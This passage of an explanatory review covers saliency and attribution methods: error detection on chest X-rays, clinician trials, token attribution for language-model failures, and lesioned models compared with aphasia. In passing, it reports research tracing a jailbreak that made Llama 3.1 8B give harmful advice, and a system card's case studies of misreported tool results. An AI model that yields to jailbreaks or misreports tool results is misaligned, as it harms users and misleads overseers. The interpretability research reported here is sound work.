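For this question, the AUROC is the probability that a correct flag has a more concentrated map than a false alarm. The convolutional network's maps were informative in Hanoi but not at the training hospital, and at Stanford they did no better than chance (0.487). The transformer's maps scored between 0.522 and 0.536 at all three sites, while its margin scored between 0.656 and 0.681.

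The signal was even weaker within individual findings. Chapagai and colleagues examined every finding-site combination with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. For the convolutional network, concentration did better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations, while the margin did in 14. For the transformer, concentration did better than chance in none of 23 combinations, while the margin did in 18.

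Changing the saliency method did not help much. With LIME and SHAP, the convolutional network's maps also had an AUROC above 0.5 in Hanoi (0.600 and 0.556) but not at the training hospital (0.496 and 0.454), so the Hanoi result is not unique to Grad-CAM. For the transformer, both methods had AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

#### Did the maps add to confidence?

A weak signal can still be useful if it contains information that a better one lacks. The researchers therefore built two error detectors. One combined the margin m with the difference g between the network's probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image. The other also included the map's concentration E:

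chance of being right = σ(γ₀ + γ₁m + γ₂g + γ₃E)

where σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They fitted the weights γ on half of the training hospital's test patients and then tried the detectors on the other half and at the new hospitals. These are the AUROCs for separating correct flags from false alarms:

| Network | Site | Without the map | With the map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
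| Convolutional | Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | Training hospital | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.000 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

The largest gain was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out any gain above 0.011. This is stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result alone, because it shows that any benefit of this measure must be very small.

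The detector that used the maps did worse in Hanoi than one that ignored them because the relationship between map concentration and error reversed. At the training hospital, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned a small negative weight for concentration (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right.

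Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi changed the weight to +0.348, but still did not clearly improve detection of false alarms. The AUROC rose by 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

A hospital with too many flags to check could keep only the half with the largest margins. In Hanoi, this would have cut the share of the convolutional network's flags that were false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have cut it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by concentration would have raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

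### How a link between maps and errors can reverse

Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the network flagged and how often each flag was wrong. An invented example shows how this can happen. Maps for an enlarged heart tend to be more concentrated on the chest than maps for infiltration, a cloudy area in the lung. Suppose that every map for an enlarged heart has a concentration of 1.9 and every map for infiltration has 1.4:

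| Hospital | Enlarged heart | Infiltration | AUROC of concentration over all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 right, 70 wrong | 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.40 |
| B | 70 right, 30 wrong | 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.60 |

All maps for a given finding have the same concentration, so concentration cannot help separate right answers from wrong ones within that finding. It seems informative across all flags because it identifies the finding, and one finding has more errors than the other. Errors are more common with concentrated maps at hospital A and less common with them at hospital B.

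The results fit this explanation fairly well. The typical AUROC within a single finding was 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer than the overall values of 0.484 and 0.618. But other differences between the hospitals may also have contributed. Some false alarms at the training hospital were probably real findings that were missing from the written reports. The X-ray beam also passed through the patient from back to front in every Hanoi image, but from front to back in almost two in five images from the training hospital.

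### Why a false alarm looks plausible

A confident false alarm occurs when something in the image produces a high score for a disease the patient doesn't have. For example, the network might mistake a blood vessel in the lung for a small tumour. The map would then highlight a plausible place for a tumour. A class activation map only divides the class score among parts of the image, so it cannot show that the evidence behind the score is misleading.

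Concentration added nothing to the margin. For flags, the two measured different things, as their correlation was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction, but what concentration measured had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

A map could expose an error caused by something outside the chest, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. However, fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map. The maps for most false alarms looked anatomically reasonable, so a doctor would have to examine the highlighted tissue to discover the error.

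In contrast, when the convolutional network missed a disease, its map for that disease was usually more concentrated than when the patient did not have it. The AUROC was 0.351 at the training hospital, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 are informative if the ranking is reversed. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network detected some evidence in the chest but not enough to reach the threshold.

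The margin already captures much of this, because a near miss lies close to the threshold. After refitting with local labels, adding concentration still improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi it helped only the convolutional network, by 0.024. These are the best results for maps in the study, but the researchers added this analysis later. It also requires labelled X-rays from the new hospital, which Chapagai and colleagues would rather use to adjust the thresholds.

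### How far the hospital study reaches

The study tested only one numerical summary of each map, and that summary ignores where in the chest the bright area lies. A radiologist may notice other details the summary leaves out, such as whether the bright area has the shape expected for the disease. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between saliency methods might behave differently from concentration, but they did not test disagreement as an error detector.

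The researchers did not have anyone read the X-rays with and without maps, so the study cannot show how radiologists would use them. Some results also rest on few cases, since only 10 of the Stanford X-rays showed a lung lesion and 16 showed a collapsed lung. For the transformer, they did not try saliency methods designed for that kind of network.

Noisy labels at the training hospital probably made error detection look harder there than it was, for both the margin and the maps. They cannot explain the failure at Stanford and in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists had agreed on the labels. Confidence is not a strong safeguard either. The margin's AUROC for flags was between 0.607 and 0.685, so many false alarms had larger margins than correct flags. The margin was the best single signal in five of the six combinations of network and site, but for the convolutional network at Stanford, agreement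 between an X-ray and its mirror image did slightly better.

### What doctors can see in a map

A doctor can catch errors by noticing misplaced maps only if correct answers have well-placed maps. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how often this is true. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of findings on Stanford X-rays, and a separate group marked the same findings to show how closely people agree. The researchers compared both groups' marks with maps from seven saliency methods.

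To avoid blaming the maps for the networks' wrong answers, the researchers scored only findings that the networks had detected correctly. Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap with the reference marks was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' overlap, and its brightest point hit the finding 29.4% less often than the radiologists' point did. The maps were worst for small findings and complicated shapes. They overlapped better than the radiologists' marks for two findings, including consolidation, where air spaces in the lung fill with fluid or other material.

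The gap was large even for findings the networks recognised very well. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the AUROC was 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. A doctor who rejected every answer with a misplaced map would reject many correct ones. Saporta and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be partly responsible, since software enlarges a map of 14 by 14 values to cover an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

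They also found that maps overlapped better with the marked areas when the network was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285), and suggest that maps may be safer to use with confident positive answers. But this analysis included false alarms, which have no marked disease to overlap with, so the correlation may partly reflect that confident answers are more often right. The hospital study gives another reason for caution, because a confident false alarm can still have a map that falls on the chest.

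### What doctors do with one

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

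Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. Two of the nine cases came without help from AI, to establish the participants' usual accuracy (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Jabbour and colleagues showed them a model's predictions for six more.

Participants' accuracy rose by 4.4% with an ordinary model and its explanations, compared with cases without AI. It fell by 11.3% with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than asking clinicians whether they find maps helpful. The study also measured what people did, which the hospital study did not, although its participants were not radiologists and judged written cases rather than actual patients.

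The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They first worked without AI, then saw its predictions, and finally saw SmoothGrad maps as well:

| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

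The AI's prediction helped significantly, but the further gain of 0.8 percentage points from adding the map was not significant. The maps always came last, so that gain could be due to having another chance to think. The averages also don't show how often the maps helped someone reject a wrong prediction. An experiment could measure this by reporting results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

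Clinicians may still like the maps. In a survey that the review also covers, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and clarity. In a randomised experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, participants preferred counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. These images did better than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But greater trust helps a patient only when the prediction is right, and Jabbour and colleagues' participants did worse when they saw predictions from a biased model.

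## Failures and damage in language models

Most saliency methods need only an input and a score, so they also work on text. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, much as an image classifier scores every label. It then adds one of these tokens to the text and repeats the calculation.

### Scores on words

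For text, an attribution method gives each word a score, which software usually displays by colouring the word. The input includes text that the model has just written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone investigating an invented fact in a summary. The highest scores may fall on earlier words of the summary. These scores can correctly show what made the invented word likely at that point, but the investigator wanted to know which part of the source document led to it. The paper calls this mix-up the self-attribution fallacy.

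High scores also often fall on tokens with little meaning. In reasoning text written by the model Gemma, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that 29.5% of four-space indents were among the top 5% of attributions. Other maps miss the relevant token but highlight one near it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined cases where a model had copied the correct answer from a text, but the answer was not among the five highest-scoring tokens. About half of these maps in one dataset with longer texts, and about a third in another, highlighted a nearby name or adjective instead.

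As with the diseased leaves, a map can mark the right evidence when the answer is wrong. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) studied a small model that fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model answered puzzles by following a chain of facts. For 286 correct answers, the facts on the correct chain had higher attribution scores than the other facts. For 69 wrong answers, the facts the model cited scored higher than most others, but not higher than the facts on the correct chain. Someone who did not know the answer could not have spotted the errors from these scores.

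### Why the wrong word won

Words that make the wrong token likely often make the right one likely too. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, therefore explained the difference between the two scores:

Δ = z(wrong token) − z(right token)

The researchers used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, to assign values to words. A positive value meant that the word favoured the wrong token, and a negative value meant that it favoured the right one.

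In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespeare's style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The researchers compared the comma with "and", which would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt clearly steered the larger Qwen3-4B away from writing a comma, but it did not have this effect in Qwen3-0.6B.

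The size of the instruction's contribution could decide whether the model writes a comma or "and". As a hypothetical example, suppose the sentence so far contributes 2.5 in favour of the comma and the instruction contributes −0.5. Then Δ is 2 and the model writes the comma. If the instruction contributed −4 instead, Δ would be −1.5 and the model would write "and".

The paper's main text describes this as giving the instruction too little weight, but an appendix reports that the same method gave "not allowed" and "commas" high importance for this decision. Both can be true if those words favoured the comma, perhaps because mentioning commas makes one more likely. In that case, the small model responded to the instruction, but in the wrong direction. A map that showed only the size of each value would hide that direction.

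### How many failures the maps explained

Tan and colleagues collected failures on four standard benchmarks, using Qwen3-4B for GAIA2 and Qwen3-0.6B for the rest. They used four other language models to identify the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the results. They then looked for a right token that would lead to a correct answer if it replaced the wrong one. They also required Δ to be above 1, which means the wrong token is more than about 2.7 times as probable as the right one.

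| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share that met the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

For IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures because they found no suitable correct token. The results therefore describe errors that a single token could have prevented. They provide little evidence about reasoning that goes wrong gradually or questions the model cannot answer.

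The percentages in the paper's table imply about 196 remaining cases, but the count in an appendix is only 57, from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. In 34 of those 57, the annotators thought the heatmap alone explained the error. The most common explanation was too little weight on a relevant word. Others involved too much weight on an irrelevant one, such as a fragment of code.

Failures in mathematics were the hardest to classify. In a first round of labelling, the annotators classified a pattern of failure in only 5 of 16 MATH cases, compared with 18 of 21 for IFEval and 12 of 19 for EvalPlus. In one of the unexplained cases, the model got a digit wrong when calculating 1.0175²⁰. Highlighting the numbers in the question does not show where such a calculation failed.

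Whether a heatmap explains an error is also a matter of judgement. The two annotators initially agreed in 47–71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% after they discussed their definitions. They knew that every answer was wrong, and the study had no matching set of correct answers, so it is unclear how often they would have found an equally convincing neglected word in the map of a correct answer.

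A test on 60 failures relied less on judgement. The researchers masked the highest-scoring words one by one until the model no longer chose the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 words with AttnLRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. The maps therefore identified words that influenced the error. But the model may then have chosen another wrong token, and the researchers did not mask random words to check how easily the choice changes anyway.

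Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures. These models corrected most of the errors, and their word scores shifted towards the right token. The researchers take this shift as evidence of genuine improvement, but the word scores roughly add up to Δ, so their total usually becomes negative when Δ does. The more informative result is that the words of the instruction began to count against the error.

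### Following influence through the layers

A map over words leaves out everything that happens between the input and the output. An attribution graph fills in the steps. In the graphs of Tan and colleagues, each node is a token at one layer. An edge from token i to token j in a later layer has the weight

edge(i → j) = Σₖ hᵢₖ × ∂(hⱼ · gⱼ)/∂hᵢₖ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at those layers, and gⱼ is the gradient of Δ with respect to hⱼ, held fixed. The weight estimates how much of token j's influence on Δ came from token i.

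One graph concerns a prompt that asked for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request first. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request, but then copied the prompt's next word, "First", instead of opening a bracket. The heatmap showed strong influence in both directions, but Δ was 5.25, so "First" was about 190 times as probable as the bracket.

In the graph, support for the bracket rose from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook support for "First". Then "First" gained at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the bracket gained only at layers 22 and 24. The graph suggests where the model's choice changed, but not why the later layers favoured copying. Switching off the contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 would test whether they caused the error.

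To test whether failures came in a few distinct types, the researchers traced how support for the wrong token built up from layer to layer in the 23 failures that the heatmap had not explained. A clustering algorithm divided the curves into groups of 13, 7 and 3. The researchers then grouped the same failures by the source of the support, such as earlier words or the marker at the start of the text. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, with a score of −0.004 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

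The researchers conclude that the structure of the graphs does not sort failures into clear types. The three groups of curves are weak evidence for such types, because this algorithm always returns as many groups as its user requests. Across the graphs, the largest shifts usually came in the last 8 of the 28 layers. The researchers recommend aiming repairs there, but these may just be the layers where the model's output is determined for any word, right or wrong.

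### Larger models

The contrastive study used models with at most 8 billion weights. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes another kind of graph, built by replacing parts of the model with a substitute network that splits activations into many separate features. The nodes between input and output are features instead of whole tokens, and someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

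Two recent projects automate that step. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used automatic descriptions to find groups of features behind a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful advice. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features by their descriptions. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the model identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also labelled 1,000 graphs of completed Wikipedia texts and had a model choose the interesting ones for people to review. Both methods make graphs much less work to read, but the results do not measure how often a graph explains a failure.

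Anthropic has used attribution graphs on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists them among the practical tools for investigating its behaviour and includes case studies of misreported tool results and unexpected switches of language. Since the company chose which behaviours to study, these cases cannot give a success rate like the 34 out of 57 in the contrastive study.

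A separate Anthropic experiment measured the usefulness of tools that read a model's activations. AI agents had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and those with the tools did no better than those that only read the transcript. This result may not apply to attribution graphs, but it shows why researchers should compare a new tool with simply reading the text.

Output probabilities can also show part of what went wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied models with up to about 70 billion weights in cases where the right answer had substantial probability but the model produced a token from a wrong answer. In models trained to follow instructions, that token's average probability rose with model size, so low confidence is a less reliable warning of this kind of error in larger models.

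### Removing attention layers

Deliberately damaging a language model lets researchers compare its word scores with those of the intact model. Language models alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers in each of five models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They removed the layers one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least, and did not retrain the models. The models answered questions from eight datasets.

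Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points. The words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest stayed similar at first, but in most models and datasets they overlapped less with the original top-ranked words as more layers were removed.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-ranked words or kept only those words:

comprehensiveness = average of [p(all words) − p(top words removed)]

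sufficiency = average of [p(all words) − p(only top words kept)]

Here p is the probability of the model's answer, and the averages cover the top 10% to 50% of words. A faithful map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. By the researchers' count, faithfulness declined in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Some of the LIME results came apart completely from accuracy:

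| Model and task | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, yes/no questions | 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 |
| Llama-3, yes/no questions | 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 |
| Llama-3, yes/no questions | 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 |
| Llama-2, yes/no questions | 0 | 77.7% | 0.282 |
| Llama-2, yes/no questions | 8 | 76.5% | 0.112 |
| Llama-3, mood of tweets | 0 | 52.0% | 0.016 |
| Llama-3, mood of tweets | 16 | 35.0% | 0.272 |

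Removing one layer from Llama-3 barely changed its accuracy on yes/no questions but cut comprehensiveness by three quarters. Removing three more layers brought comprehensiveness almost back to its original level. On tweets, the badly damaged model had more faithful maps than the intact one.

Comprehensiveness can also fall just because pruning makes the model less confident, as Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing comprehensiveness by the original probability, as Khalid and colleagues did for X-rays, would reduce this problem.

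Four people also marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts. The words highlighted in the maps matched these marks about equally well before and after pruning. A user would therefore have found the maps about as sensible after pruning, even where they had become less faithful. However, the annotators often disagreed, so this comparison could miss moderate changes.

In 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, pruning also widened the gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right.

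### Diagnosis from symptoms

Some researchers diagnose damaged language models without maps, using tests for aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged the language model OLMoE. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers replaced the weights of chosen experts with random numbers. When they damaged the top 10% of the experts that had proved important for grammar, the model's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair fell from 75.4% to 57.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the damaged model repeated "classic"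 five times in a row. After the researchers retrained the other experts on everyday conversations, accuracy recovered to 65.4%.

Several of the same researchers controlled for the amount of damage in a later study, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They trained copies of two models on transcripts from patients with either kind of aphasia and noted which components contributed most. They then damaged these components, up to 2% of the total, in the original models. This lowered scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test more than damaging the same number of random components did. After the damage linked to Broca's aphasia, OLMoE answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes".

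This result shows that the chosen components matter for language, but not that they correspond to a type of aphasia. The components that contribute most to learning patients' speech may matter for any speech. In the model without experts, the two kinds of targeted damage produced similar scores. A stricter control would damage components that matter equally for ordinary conversation.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested whether symptoms reveal which part of a model is damaged. In five models with about a billion weights each, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in a single attention or feed-forward matrix. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, such as missing words or endless repetition.

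At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Feed-forward damage shifted outputs towards unclear meaning (by 2.2 percentage points), stock phrases (1.7) and drifting off topic (1.6). Attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and the sound structure of words. The distance between the two symptom profiles, which combines the differences in all symptoms, was 3.73 percentage points and rose to 8.05 when the researchers removed a matrix completely.

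The difference is statistically reliable but of little use for diagnosing a single output. If half the outputs came from each kind of damage, guessing "feed-forward" whenever there is a symptom and "attention" otherwise would be right for 59.4% of the feed-forward outputs and 43.2% of the attention outputs, or 51.3% overall. Using the whole pattern of symptoms over many outputs should work better, but the study did not test how accurately it identifies the damaged part.

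The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damage. Missing grammatical words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and false starts were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the network. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, removing parts of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so a test like this could easily miss a local fault in a larger model.

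Roll and colleagues also compared the damaged models with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech mostly from people with aphasia. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' outputs. Repetitive loops occurred in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the outputs. Some of the looping comes from always choosing the most probable next token, which tends to make language models repeat themselves. The researchers conclude that the effects of particular lesions can resemble a type of aphasia, but that the overall patterns differ greatly.
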